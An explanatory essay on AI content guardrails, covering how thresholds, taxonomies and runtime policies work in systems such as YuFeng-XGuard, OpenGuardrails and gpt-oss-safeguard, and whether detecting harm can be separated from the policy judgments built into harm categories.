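# Can detecting harm be separated from deciding what is forbidden?

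## How content guardrails work and what separation would mean

A content guardrail is a model or program that checks the text or images going into or out of an AI system and flags or blocks some. Companies put guardrails around chatbots and image generators, and much the same software screens posts on forums and marketplaces and in games. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of governing AI systems while they run, describes a layer between model and user that inspects outputs, and optionally inputs, and blocks or changes whatever violates a documented policy. That layer may be a separate classifier (a model that sorts items into categories), the main model checking its own output, or a fixed set of rules such as a list of banned phrases.

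A vendor usually builds the guardrail, and an operator, the company or institution that runs the service, states what is forbidden there. That statement, which can be written in words, settings or code, is the policy. The verdict is the guardrail's finding that an item does or does not violate the policy. Many vendors describe a division of labour in which the model detects risk and the operator supplies a policy, which the operator can change at will. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes the two halves of its guardrail as "what the text implies" and "what the product wants to block". Whether the first half is free of policy is an open question, because its categories, labels and cut-offs may already contain choices about what to forbid.

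### From item to action

A guardrail takes an item, such as a user's message, a model's answer or an image, and turns it into a description, usually one far shorter than the item. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for a free checking service, shows the result for a single frame from a war film. The service returns thirteen numbers between 0 and 1, one per category. Violence scores 0.86, graphic violence scores 0.38, and every other category scores close to 0. Each number comes with a true-or-false flag, which in this case is true for violence and false for graphic violence. OpenAI set the cut-offs for those flags, but an operator can ignore them and use the numbers instead.

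The numbers that guardrails return mean different things at different vendors. OpenAI's numbers express the model's confidence that an item belongs in a category, so 0.86 for violence does not mean "very violent". A severity score is a single number meant to measure how harmful an item is. Microsoft grades severity as safe, low, medium or high in four main categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A guardrail's taxonomy is its list of harm categories and their definitions. Some systems instead record attributes, which are single features such as "shows a real weapon", before anyone applies a policy.

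Then comes the comparison with the policy. In the simplest arrangement the policy is a list of active categories plus a threshold, the score at which the guardrail flags an item. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, spell out the arithmetic for their own system. The model's first word of output is either "safe" or "unsafe", and before choosing it the model computes a raw score for each, say *s* and *u*. The probability of "unsafe" is

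p = eᵘ / (eˢ + eᵘ)

and the verdict is "unsafe" whenever p reaches the threshold. With *u* = 2 and *s* = 1, p comes to 0.73. The guardrail flags the item at a threshold of 0.5 or 0.7 and passes it at 0.8. The operator sends the threshold and the list of active categories along with each request, so two customers can run one model under different policies at the same moment.

A policy can also be written in prose. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model that takes a written policy and an item to judge, then returns a conclusion with its reasoning. Settings and prose are both runtime policies when the operator supplies them at the moment of judgment, rather than having them fixed in training. Older classifiers instead learn from thousands of examples that people have labeled safe or unsafe, and, as OpenAI points out, they are not given the policy behind the labels.

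Finally, the service chooses an action, which the verdict alone does not determine. It can block the item, pass it, send it to a human reviewer, warn the user or suspend the account. OpenAI tells operators to treat its scores "as signals for your application's policy, not as an automatic blocking decision". Some systems use two thresholds. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests a filter that blocks prompts scoring above an upper threshold and sends those scoring below a lower one straight to the chatbot. For prompts in between, the chatbot answers, and the filter then scores the answer and blocks it if the score is 0.50 or more.

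Operators do not control every setting. According to *Beyond Training*, Google's Vertex AI lets them choose among five thresholds for each of four categories, but they cannot configure its filters for child sexual abuse material and personal information. Some settings are also confusing. Microsoft labels its "low" threshold the least restrictive, although it flags the most content, everything from low severity upwards. Verdicts can change even when an operator leaves its policy alone. OpenAI warns that it keeps upgrading the underlying model, so policies that rely on its scores may need recalibrating.

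### One post under three policies

For example, someone might post this about lisinopril, a prescription drug for high blood pressure: "If 10 mg of lisinopril does nothing after two weeks, go up to 20. That's what I did."

The taxonomy in *YuFeng-XGuard* covers this under "Medicine", a category for unqualified people offering diagnoses, treatment plans or prescriptions. Suppose the guardrail assigns the post to that category with a probability of 0.70. In their own tests, the developers used a threshold of 0.5 for text from users and 0.8 for text from chatbots, so the post would count as unsafe if a user wrote it but safe if a chatbot did. Neither OpenAI's thirteen categories nor Microsoft's four include medical advice, so an operator relying on either would have little basis for judging the post.

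We can check the post against three real policies. The *Community Guidelines* of Mayo Clinic Connect, a hospital's patient forum, invite members to share their own experience but not to tell others what they should do. The post's first sentence breaks that guideline, but its second sentence alone would not.

For the marketplace, the British version of eBay's *Prescription drugs, supplements, and OTC drugs policy* bans the sale of prescription drugs. It does not ban dosage advice itself, and it requires business sellers of ordinary over-the-counter medicines to explain how to use the product. If the post appears in a product review, it does not violate this policy. If it appears in a listing that offers lisinopril, the listing violates the policy because of the sale, not the advice.

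The children's app is Roblox, a games platform with many young users. Roblox's *2025 H2 California Terms of Service Transparency Report* gives the rule in force in the second half of 2025, which prohibited the "discussion, depiction, or promotion" of some regulated goods, including pharmaceutical products. Under that wording, it doesn't matter whether the post gives advice or tells a story, because either one discusses the drug. A moderator could still hesitate, because the rule refers to "controlled substances such as pharmaceutical products", and lisinopril is not a controlled substance in the usual legal sense. The table is based on the broader reading and classifies the post as a comment with nothing for sale.

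| Step | Hospital forum | Marketplace | Children's app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | The lisinopril post | The same | The same |
| Description | Names a prescription drug; tells the reader to change a dose; reports the writer's own use; offers nothing for sale | The same | The same |
| What would break the policy | Telling another member what to do | Offering a prescription drug for sale | Discussing a pharmaceutical product |
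| Verdict | Violation | No violation | Violation |
| Action | Moderators may remove the post | None | A warning, removal or limits on the account |

The last three rows differ between services. The first two stay the same only because someone who had already read all three policies wrote the description in the second row, and it contains every feature that any of the policies depends on. Researchers build tests for image guardrails in the same way. In *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), the same image can require different verdicts under different rules.

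### Measuring whether verdicts are right

Most of the evidence on guardrails comes as precision, recall and F1. Suppose the hospital forum receives 100 posts, of which 10 break its guidelines. The guardrail flags 12 posts, and 8 of those are among the 10. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 8 out of 12, or 0.67. Recall is the share of violations that the guardrail catches, 8 out of 10, or 0.80. F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum:

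F1 = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73

Accuracy would make a bad guardrail look good here, since one that flagged nothing would still classify 90 of every 100 posts correctly. F1 doesn't show how a guardrail's errors divide between missed violations and false alarms. A guardrail with precision of 0.80 and recall of 0.67 also gets 0.73, though it misses a third of the violations.

Wang and Li explain that a lower threshold raises recall by catching borderline cases, while a higher one raises precision by dropping low-confidence flags. Better engineering can reduce this tradeoff but can't always eliminate it. For some policies, no program can decide every case correctly. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) argues that whoever sets such a policy has to choose between blocking too much and passing too much, and should be open about that choice.

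All three measures depend on a policy, because the policy determines which flags are correct. Suppose the same 100 posts appear on the marketplace, where only 3 break the rules, and the same 12 flags include all 3. Precision falls to 0.25, recall rises to 1.00 and F1 drops to 0.40, even though the guardrail has not changed.

### What labellers judge and how policies are written

Training or scoring a guardrail requires examples labeled with the right answers. People usually supply the labels, though other models increasingly do. Labelers may be asked whether a feature is present ("Does this post tell another person what dose to take?"), which produces a descriptive label, or whether someone has broken a rule ("Does this post break the forum's guidelines?"), which produces a normative label. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues found that people label the same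 objects differently depending on which kind of question they are asked. This suggests that normative labels don't follow automatically from descriptive ones, even when the guidelines are known.

Policies also differ in how much they leave to the person applying them. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55, fixes its conditions in advance, while a standard, such as "drive reasonably", gets its content when someone applies it. eBay's ban on dental products with more than 0.1% hydrogen peroxide is a rule, and a laboratory could check it. Mayo Clinic Connect tells members to avoid typing in all capitals, which a short program can detect. It also tells them that "mutual respect is essential", which is a standard, and it is much harder to say in advance which features of a post would determine whether it is respectful. Many norms fall between the two. The forum's guideline against telling others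 what to do looks like a rule, but it is unclear whether a member who writes "I'd ask your doctor about 20 mg" has broken it.

### Three strengths of the separation claim

The separation claim is that a guardrail can describe content without referring to any policy and then compute the verdict from that description. People can mean quite different things by this claim.

The strong form of the separation claim is that one description of an item, made without seeing any policy, is enough to determine the verdict under every policy. Let D(x) be the description of an item x, and V(x, P) the correct verdict on x under policy P. The claim is then that a single D exists such that, for every policy P, some function g, which may differ between policies, gives V(x, P) = g(D(x)). If D(x) were the whole item, this would be trivially true, because g could do all the judging. The claim therefore has content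 only when the description leaves something out. It can then be refuted by finding two items that share a description but that some policy treats differently. Suppose "go up to 20 mg" and "I went up to 20 mg" are both described as "Medicine, 0.70". The hospital forum forbids the first and welcomes the second, so no threshold on that score can give both correct verdicts.

The limited form makes the same claim, but only for a named family of policies. The description in the table satisfies it for the three policies there, under the readings given. A fourth policy that banned advice from people without medical training would require a fact that the description lacks. The value of a limited claim therefore depends on how varied the family is and on whether anyone has tried policies outside it. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) examines both for images. It trains and tests a guardrail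 on five policies with different category lists, and also trains on one policy and tests on others that the model has not seen.

The weakest form of separation requires only an interface where the operator can edit the policy without retraining the model. In the same notation, the guardrail computes some function f(x, P) of the item and policy together, and no D is needed. OpenAI describes gpt-oss-safeguard this way, as a model that takes two inputs at once. A guardrail could fully meet this version and still check a post for different things each time the policy changed.

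Vendors tend to blur the difference between making a policy editable and separating harm detection from it. *YuFeng-XGuard* claims to decouple risk perception from policy enforcement, but an operator's custom policy goes into the same prompt as the text, before the model's first judgment. *SingGuard* (2026) also uses the word "decouples", for a guardrail whose decisions depend on whichever policy is active. Both designs let the operator edit the policy, but that does not show that either one describes the text independently of the policy.

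There are three main views on whether detecting harm can be separated from deciding what is forbidden. The first is that it can be, because a guardrail can report what an item contains and leave all decisions about what to forbid to the operator's policy. The second is that it can't, because whoever chose the categories, labelled the examples and set the cut-offs was already choosing what to forbid. The third, which draws on how courts divide questions of fact from questions of law, is that the separation is only a choice about who decides what, so the line falls wherever people want one party's judgment to stop and another's to begin.

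## The case that detection can be kept apart from policy

People who want to separate detection from policy argue that engineers should be responsible for whether a guardrail identifies content correctly, and operators for which content is allowed. If a guardrail fails to detect that the lisinopril post tells someone to change a dose, that is an error wherever the post appears. An operator that allows dosage advice has made a policy choice, which people may dislike even when the guardrail detects the advice correctly.

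Supporters of the separation say that training mixes detection with policy in older guardrails. *YuFeng-XGuard* argues that most guardrails learn their definitions of risk from labeled examples, so the definitions end up inside the model, where an operator can't edit them. OpenAI makes a similar point about its own older classifiers. The company Zentropi and researchers at Stanford make the boldest claim for an alternative. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) present a small model that labels content under any written policy, and they say developers can use it to enforce diverse standards "without relying on predefined value judgments".

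### How YuFeng-XGuard works

Alibaba released YuFeng-XGuard in two sizes, with 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. Both have 28 built-in risk categories taken from S-Eval, a public test suite. The prompt lists a short code for each category, such as "med" for Medicine, and "sec" for safe, followed by the text to judge. The model's first token (the smallest unit of text it writes) is one of these codes.

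In choosing that token, the model assigns a probability to every code, and the probability of the chosen code serves as its confidence. The operator can set a different threshold for each category. If the model chooses risk category *c* with probability *s*, and the threshold for that category is *τ*, the verdict is

unsafe if s ≥ τ, and safe otherwise.

The service can stop there, which keeps the check fast, or let the model go on to write an explanation for a reviewer.

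The formula tests only the chosen category, so an operator can use thresholds to pass items that the model would have flagged, but not to catch items that it has classified as safe. Suppose the model gives the lisinopril post a probability of 0.40 for Medicine, 0.35 for Physical Health (a category that includes unverified medical advice) and 0.25 for safe. The two risk categories total 0.75, but the post passes at a threshold of 0.5 because Medicine reaches only 0.40. If safe instead gets 0.51 and Medicine 0.49, the model chooses "sec", and lowering the Medicine threshold won't flag the post.

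To catch more, the operator needs a dynamic policy, the developers' term for a set of rules in ordinary language that the operator adds to the prompt. Only the larger model supports this. A rule can create a new category, widen an existing one or narrow it, and several rules can apply at once. One of the published examples narrows Medicine to text that encourages readers to buy prescription drugs through unofficial channels. Under that rule, the lisinopril post should be classified as safe, because it doesn't mention where to buy the drug. Another example widens Dangerous Weapons to cover any topic related to guns, even where a chatbot has refused to discuss it.

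The developers had to train the model to follow such rules, and they did so with counterfactual policies, which are invented rules that keep or reverse the label on an existing example:

1. A larger "teacher" model receives a text with its original label and writes several rules. Its instructions are either to reverse the label or to keep it. For a safe text, it might write a rule that bans exactly this kind of content, or one that widens a category but leaves this text outside it.
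2. The teacher then receives only the text and the rules, and writes a fresh judgment with an explanation. The developers added this step because a model that writes the rule and the judgment together can invent a justification for a bad rule.
3. Another model checks whether the judgment follows from the rules. The developers discard the example if it does not.

The examples that keep a label matter as much as those that reverse it. If every added rule reversed the label, the model could learn to switch its answer whenever a rule appeared, regardless of the rule's content. With both kinds of example, the same text is safe under one policy and unsafe under another, so the model can't fit both labels from the text alone. *YuFeng-XGuard* describes the aim as making the model separate its judgments from "inherent content biases" and rely on the boundaries in the policy.

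### Where policy enters the other designs

With OpenGuardrails, an operator sets policy by choosing the active categories and the threshold. Wang and Li give the examples of a creative-writing platform that turns off political filtering and a financial institution that concentrates on leaked data and fraudulent advice. The software rewrites the model's prompt to match the active categories, whereas the threshold applies only after the model has computed its probability of "unsafe".

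Since OpenGuardrails compares "unsafe" directly with "safe", its threshold can make the guardrail stricter as well as looser. At 0.3, it flags some items that the model rates as more likely safe than unsafe. However, with these settings the operator can only choose from the vendor's list of harms, not describe a new kind. The preset names could also mislead. Wang and Li call 0.3 "low" and 0.7 "high", although they say elsewhere that higher sensitivity means acting on weaker signals, which would require a lower threshold.

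In practice, too, customers start with the vendor's defaults. Thomas Wang, who runs the company, told the trade news site Help Net Security that each new customer begins with a one-week trial. During that week the system uses default sensitivity, checks only high-risk categories such as self-harm or violence, and collects data for calibration.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies a written policy, which it reads before it starts to reason, instead of fixed categories that the operator can adjust. The policy doesn't have to be about harm in the usual sense. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could screen for posts about cheating, or a review site for reviews that look fake. The method comes from an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it when its judgments under a policy matched those of human experts.

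Internally, however, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers on subjects such as biology and self-harm to pick out relevant content first, then has Safety Reasoner apply the detailed policy only to that content. This comes close to the division of labor that vendors advertise, but Safety Reasoner never checks content that the first classifiers miss, so rewriting the policy can't help catch it.

One way to compare these designs is to suppose that an operator saves its scores and later changes its policy. If the operator can work out the new verdicts from the saved scores, those scores didn't depend on the part of the policy that changed. But if the model has to process every item again, it was applying the policy as it read the items.

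| Guardrail | What the operator changes | Where the change enters | Are saved scores enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | Threshold for one category | After the model scores the text | Yes |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Dynamic policy | In the prompt, before the first token | No |
| OpenGuardrails | Sensitivity threshold | After the model scores the text | Yes |
| OpenGuardrails | Active categories | In the prompt, before the first token | No |
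| gpt-oss-safeguard | Written policy | In the prompt, before the reasoning | No |

The two settings that pass this test are both thresholds. An operator can change what a category means, or which categories count, only before the model judges the item. The same is true of *SingGuard*, whether the operator uses its default categories or writes custom rules.

An earlier design comes closer to the strong form of the separation claim. *SafetyAnalyst* (2024) has a model list the harms and benefits that answering a prompt might cause, including who would be affected, how likely each effect is and how soon it would come. A simple formula with visible weights then combines the list into a verdict. In the earlier notation, the list is D(x) and the formula is g. The formula uses only the list, so an operator can change the weights and recompute old verdicts without analyzing the prompts again. The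 operator can also fit the weights to labels from a particular person or group.

Weights can only affect the harms and benefits on the list. Annotators broadly agreed that these were plausible, but a plausible list can still leave out what a given policy needs. On the hospital forum, for example, the list might be much the same whether a member gives dosage advice or reports a personal experience.

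### Who should get the definitions right?

The designers disagree about how much to ask of the operator. *YuFeng-XGuard* objects that guardrails like gpt-oss-safeguard often shift "the burden of correctness" onto the written policy. If the operator writes a poor rule, even a guardrail that works perfectly will enforce it. The paper also says that confidence scores in such designs have no common scale, so 0.8 under one policy may not mean the same as 0.8 under another. YuFeng-XGuard therefore provides a default policy that works when the operator writes nothing.

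The purpose of OpenAI's design is to leave the definitions to the developer, who "always decides what policy to use" and can set them to suit the product. On this view, a vendor's default will often be wrong for someone.

OpenAI has since supplied some of the best evidence for Alibaba's objection. Its *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) acknowledges that classifiers like gpt-oss-safeguard "depend on clear definitions", and that even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules. This can lead to gaps in protection, inconsistent enforcement and filters that block too much. OpenAI therefore published ready-made policies on six subjects, from graphic violence to age-restricted goods, with advice from outside groups including Common Sense Media. It calls them a starting point and encourages developers to adapt them. A developer who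 uses them unchanged is adopting OpenAI's decisions about what to forbid, but can at least read them.

*GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, an online tutorial on writing policies for the model, warns that small changes in a policy's wording may shift the model's behavior, and advises against qualifiers such as "generally" and "usually".

YuFeng-XGuard also needs someone to write the definitions. Its developers concede that dynamic policies work only if the operator's instructions are clear and consistent, and that the default policy may need careful adjustment to local law and culture. An operator that adds a custom rule is responsible for getting it right, as with gpt-oss-safeguard, while one that adds none relies on Alibaba to have got the defaults right. The disagreement is therefore over who should write the definitions and whether the operator can see them.

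### What operators gain from separation

The most immediate benefit is that a team can revise a policy by editing a document, without collecting the new examples and labels needed to retrain a classifier. OpenAI often launches a model under strict policies and then adjusts them as it learns which risks are real. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guardrails that receive their policy at the moment of judgment, presents this ease of revision as the reason for the whole approach. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production system that stores each version of the guardrail as a configuration change, which colleagues review before it takes effect. This lets a team change the policy without releasing new software.

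Despite these savings, OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing in some of its recent launches. It also finds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that developers facing more complex risks may prefer to train one.

Operators also need different policies. Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that a company living on advertising may want to remove whatever upsets advertisers, while a nonprofit community may care more about posts that make members feel unwelcome. Reddit and Mastodon leave many rules to their communities, so a single platform can need dozens of policies. Laws differ too. One of YuFeng-XGuard's examples narrows its terrorism category to praise for leaders of organizations that the United Nations or the Chinese government recognizes as terrorist. An operator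 in Canada could quickly substitute a different list.

But settings alone may not handle all such differences. Wang and Li write that OpenGuardrails needs region-specific fine-tuning (further training on new examples) to adapt to different legal and cultural requirements, and their company sells this as a service. If an operator has to retrain the model to get local standards right, the original model already contained somebody else's standards, and adjusting the category switches and threshold wasn't enough to replace them.

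A written policy also makes it easier to see who is responsible. A user who objects to a removal can point to the rule and to the operator that adopted it. With an older classifier, the operator can blame the vendor's model, and the vendor can blame the labels. ROOST, which promotes open safety tools and worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, makes a similar case for public openness in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*. It argues that closed systems concentrate risk and that open ones let outsiders improve the process. Publishing a taxonomy isn't enough to make a system open in this way. Chakrabarti and colleagues observe that some systems with open taxonomies keep secret the severity data that sets their enforcement thresholds.

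An auditor needs to be able to read the policy and to know that it produced the verdict. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test in which the model received several policies together and got credit for an item only if it was right under all of them. The larger model succeeded on 46.3% of items. Its accuracy on each policy may have been much higher, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would score about 47%. Still, an auditor could not have learned from the written policies alone what the guardrail did with a large share of the items. OpenAI also warns that the model's reasoning can include language that doesn't reflect the policy it received.

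*ConsisGuard* (2026) finds that a guardrail detects harm less accurately when its policy, reasoning and decision are less consistent with one another. This is a correlation, but it means that an auditor can't assume a sensible explanation led to the decision.

YuFeng-XGuard writes its explanation after its decision, so the explanation can't have led to the decision. When the developers put the explanation first, in a version trained with 2 million examples, F1 fell by 0.15 to 2.29 points in all eight groups of tests. They concluded that the model's reasoning did not consistently support accurate judgments. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) largely removed the gap, but they left it out of the final model because it did little for the fast mode they wanted.

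In one of their own examples, a custom rule widens the pornography category to cover suggestive descriptions of body parts such as collarbones, if they use more than three adjectives. The test sentence describes a woman's "delicate, slender, porcelain-white fingers" moving along the "smooth, elegant curve" of her collarbone. The model flags it with a confidence of 0.90. Its output gives a count of four adjectives for the collarbone but lists five, three of which describe the fingers. The explanation is therefore wrong, and the verdict may be too, since on a strict count neither body part gets more than three. The written rule was still useful here, because anyone auditing the verdict can count the adjectives and challenge it.

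Most of these benefits require only that the operator can edit the policy and others can read it. They are good reasons to build guardrails this way, but they aren't evidence for the stronger forms of the separation claim.

### Testing the claim on YuFeng-XGuard itself

If the operator adds no dynamic policy, YuFeng-XGuard has the structure that separation requires. The description D(x) is a list of 29 probabilities, one for each risk category and one for safe, and the thresholds turn the list into a verdict. Operators can use the same list if their policies differ only in the threshold for each category. This fits the limited form of the separation claim, for a narrow family of policies. The smaller model offers only this form of separation.

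Under a dynamic policy, the probabilities depend on the rules as well as the text, so changing the policy changes the description. In the terrorism example, the text sympathizes with an armed group and calls its violence a form of struggle. Under the narrowed rule, the model classifies the text as safe with a confidence of 0.45. An operator with a broader rule couldn't use that output, because neither the code nor the number records the sympathy. The optional explanation happens to mention it, but the verdict doesn't use the explanation. For custom policies, the design therefore supports only the weakest form of the claim.

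A defender could reply that the separation happens inside the model, which first interprets the text and then applies whatever rules it has been given. A model that computes g(D(x), P), where the reading D(x) doesn't depend on the policy P, could fit every example in counterfactual training. But so could a model that looks for different features whenever the policy changes, and we can't tell from the verdicts alone which kind of model YuFeng-XGuard is.

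Another published example gives some reason for doubt. An e-commerce rule bans a long list of goods, including "wildlife and hunting tools", and a user asks for selling points for a mousetrap that can also catch weasels. The model flags the request with a confidence of 0.67. In its explanation, it cites wildlife protection laws, licensing and environmental compliance, none of which the rule mentions. The model wrote the explanation after choosing its label, so these may not be its actual reasons. But *SafePyramid* warns about this kind of problem, where guardrails rely on safety priors from earlier training instead of the policy they are given.

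The built-in categories are a harder problem for the separation claim. When the model judges a text under the default policy, the prompt names a category such as "Medicine" but doesn't define it. *YuFeng-XGuard* explains that the model learns the standards for these categories implicitly during training, which is the same arrangement the developers criticize in older guardrails.

The developers also had to make those standards consistent. The training data came from many public sources, each with its own implicit idea of what was safe, and when the developers relabeled everything under one taxonomy, some items switched from safe to unsafe or the other way round. They removed some of these conflicting items, about 10% of the data, and trained the model to detect risk using the rest. Some of the conflicts were probably labeling errors, but the developers describe the removal as harmonizing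 different standards.

The developers' experiments strongly suggest that these defaults are themselves a policy. To compare YuFeng-XGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, which needs a written policy before it can judge anything, they gave gpt-oss-safeguard the annotation standards they had developed for YuFeng-XGuard's training data. Those standards define risk perception in YuFeng-XGuard, so an operator that runs it on its default settings is enforcing a policy that Alibaba chose, even though the prompt doesn't contain the policy's standards.

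## The case that harm categories already contain policy

*YuFeng-XGuard* calls its own categories a "built-in, default safety policy", so its developers acknowledge that they made choices. They could reply that an operator who dislikes those choices can replace them. People who think detection and policy are inseparable would still object that nobody can identify harassment, extremism or unethical conduct without already taking a position on how people should behave. In their view, replacing one vendor's categories only brings in someone else's position.

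### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Philosophers call words such as "cruel", "selfish" and "rude" thick because they both describe and evaluate an act. Thin words such as "wrong" and "good" evaluate an act but barely describe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* uses the example of "selfish". Calling an act selfish means that the person put their own interests ahead of other people's, and normally implies that the act was bad in some way.

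If the description in a thick word can be separated from the evaluation, a guardrail can report the description and leave the evaluation to the operator. John McDowell argued that the two can't be separated, and Bernard Williams, who introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985, repeated the argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* explains it with the word "chaste". If "chaste" were a plain description with approval added, an outsider who understood nothing of the sexual morality behind the word could learn the description, ignore the approval, and correctly predict which new cases the community would call chaste. McDowell thought that no such outsider could do this, and therefore that no plain description can settle which cases the word covers. The outsider doesn't have to share the community's values, but Williams held that even an anthropologist must "grasp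 imaginatively" the point of the word.

Simon Blackburn replied that we need to separate description from evaluation to criticize how people use words like "cute". When men call adult women "cute", he argued, they are responding with admiration or desire to an infantile, unthreatening appearance. To object to that response, we have to be able to identify the appearance without the admiration. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that McDowell's side can accept that "cute" has something to do with an infantile appearance and still say that no such feature makes admiration appropriate. They deny only that a non-evaluative description picks out exactly the cases the word covers.

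Elstein and Hurka (2009) defend separability more carefully in *From thick to thin*. They concede that McDowell's argument is persuasive against simple analyses like Blackburn's, in which a description determines what the word applies to and an evaluation is added to it. In their own analysis, the description only partly determines what the word applies to. To call an act selfish is to say that it is wrong because of some way in which it favors the agent's happiness over other people's, without specifying which way. Someone who thinks we must weigh everyone's happiness equally will call it selfish to take 10 units of happiness for oneself when 11 could go to others. Someone who thinks people may favor themselves to some extent will disagree, but may still call it selfish to prefer 10 units for oneself to 1,000 for others.

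They argue that other thick words have a second evaluation inside the description. Courage involves accepting harm for goods that outweigh it, so we can't tell whether an act was courageous without knowing which goals are good. They imagine someone who sacrifices her career for a purely symbolic protest. People who value symbolic acts for their own sake may call her courageous, while people who care only about results will call her foolhardy, even if both groups agree on everything that happened.

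Elstein and Hurka divide the meaning of "selfish" into parts, which may save separability as a theory of meaning but doesn't help a guardrail vendor much. They still agree with McDowell that nobody can work out which acts are selfish without making an evaluation. A guardrail has to sort items, so it needs an evaluation too. Nobody has to write that evaluation down, because the guardrail can learn it from examples labeled by people with some moral outlook. If it then sorts new cases as those people would, it has probably learned their outlook.

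### Harm as a setback and harm as a wrong

*Harm* (Cohen, 2018) describes two senses of the word that the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished. In one sense, people are harmed when something sets back their interests, meaning the things in which they have a stake. In the other, to harm people is to wrong them or treat them unjustly. The harm principle, which allows interference with people's liberty only to prevent harm to others, requires both, so Feinberg counted only setbacks that are also wrongs.

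Neither sense of harm is enough by itself. Feinberg noted that an earthquake can cause enormous harm in the ordinary sense but doesn't invade anyone's interests as a person can. He also imagined someone so frail that a sneeze could blow them over. The sneeze would set back that person's interests, but the sneezer would have done nothing wrong.

Online content has the same problem. An honest review reporting that a restaurant gave five people food poisoning sets back the owner's interests. An invented review, possibly in the same words, does too, but it also wrongs the owner. A guardrail that detected every setback would flag both reviews. Flagging only the invented one would require information about what happened and a judgment about what reviewers owe restaurants.

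Joseph Raz concluded that harm is "a normative concept" that takes its specific meaning from some moral theory. Tahzib argues in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle* that if we have to know what people owe one another before we can identify a harm, then the fact that something is harmful can't explain why we should forbid it. By the same reasoning, an operator that sets its guardrail to block harmful content has not yet specified what to block. Feinberg similarly conceded that the harm principle, without further norms, is a "mere empty receptacle".

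But some philosophers define harm without appealing to morality, as Tahzib also explains. One such definition counts an event as harmful if it leaves someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. A guardrail could try to estimate this and leave the operator to decide what counts as a wrong, as the separation claim requires. Someone would still have to choose a baseline for the comparison. In Cohen's example, a man in a boat turns away from a drowning swimmer. He has set back her interests if we compare her with a person on dry land, but not if we compare her with how she was before he arrived. A vendor could choose one baseline and publish it. But guardrail taxonomies generally don't define harm this way, and often include the wrong in the definition, with words such as "illegal", "unlicensed" and "unqualified".

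### Three categories taken apart

YuFeng-XGuard's default list has several categories like this. For three of them, the table separates what someone could observe from what depends on a law or a moral view.

| Category | What someone could observe | What depends on a law or a moral view |
|---|---|---|
| Social Disruption: incitement to riots, illegal assemblies and other severe disruption of social order | The text urges people to gather at a certain place and time, or to block a road | Which gatherings are illegal; what social order is; how much disruption is severe |
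| Social Ethics: violating widely accepted moral standards, for example by promoting cheating or extreme selfishness | The text offers to write a student's essay, or advises someone to keep a whole inheritance | Whether the university allows such help; whose standards count; how much selfishness is extreme |
| Medicine: diagnoses, treatment plans or prescriptions from people without professional qualifications | The text names a drug and tells the reader to change the dose | Which qualifications count; what an unqualified person may say |

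In the Social Disruption category, the word "illegal" makes the verdict depend on a government's laws. The same post calling people to a candlelit vigil in the main square may be lawful in one city and unlawful in another. A model that has learned to recognize illegal assemblies has therefore learned one country's law, or a rough mixture of several. Where the law bans peaceful protest, the category covers it, although some operators would want their guardrail to allow it.

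The Medicine category depends partly on whether the writer is qualified. If a pharmacist and a taxi driver both post the advice about lisinopril, only the taxi driver clearly falls under the definition, but a guardrail that receives only the text can't tell them apart. It has to guess or treat everybody as unqualified. Treating everybody as unqualified makes the policy stricter than its wording, even if nobody decided to make it stricter.

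Social Ethics contains the most evaluation of the three. Its definition covers only "extreme" selfishness, so someone has to decide where ordinary selfishness ends and extreme selfishness begins. This is the same disagreement as in Elstein and Hurka's example of 10 units against 11, except that selfishness in real posts can rarely be measured in units. Including the category also means taking a side in an old argument about whether immorality is a reason for coercion. Feinberg observed in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle* that enforcing morality by law seems to pose a dilemma, which disappears only if we assume that all immoral conduct is socially harmful. Listing violations of accepted morality as a safety risk comes close to making that assumption.

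The developers chose S-Eval's taxonomy because they worried that a new, proprietary standard "could introduce its own biases and inconsistencies". Outsiders can inspect S-Eval's open standard, and Alibaba didn't write it to suit this product. But every operator that uses the default still adopts the moral and legal judgments in its definitions.

### What harmonizing the labels decides

The original labels in YuFeng-XGuard's training data were themselves judgments, and the developers removed some items whose labels conflicted with the new taxonomy. *YuFeng-XGuard* gives a figure of about 10% of the data, but doesn't make clear whether this covers all the items whose labels changed or only those removed. Either way, the new taxonomy conflicted with the old labels on at least about a tenth of the data.

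Removing contested items from the training data can settle the dispute in favor of one side. Suppose that one source labels calls to join an unlicensed march as safe, another labels them as unsafe, and the new taxonomy counts them as unsafe. Only the first source's labels change. Whether the developers keep those items with their new labels or remove them, the model learns that such calls are unsafe, because all the remaining examples are labeled that way. If the items are removed, the remaining data also contains no sign that the sources disagreed.

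Language models such as Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 did the relabeling. One model proposed a label with reasons, and a more capable one checked it. *SingGuard*, from Ant Group, describes a similar process. Its developers set aside items from "policy gray zones" and items whose labels might flip, had several models annotate them again, and kept only those on which the models' judgments were consistent. They also discarded items that failed a further check on whether they were safe or unsafe. This filtering probably removes many plain errors, but the remaining examples come disproportionately from subjects on which language models already agree. The models may agree because they learned from similar text rather than because people agree.

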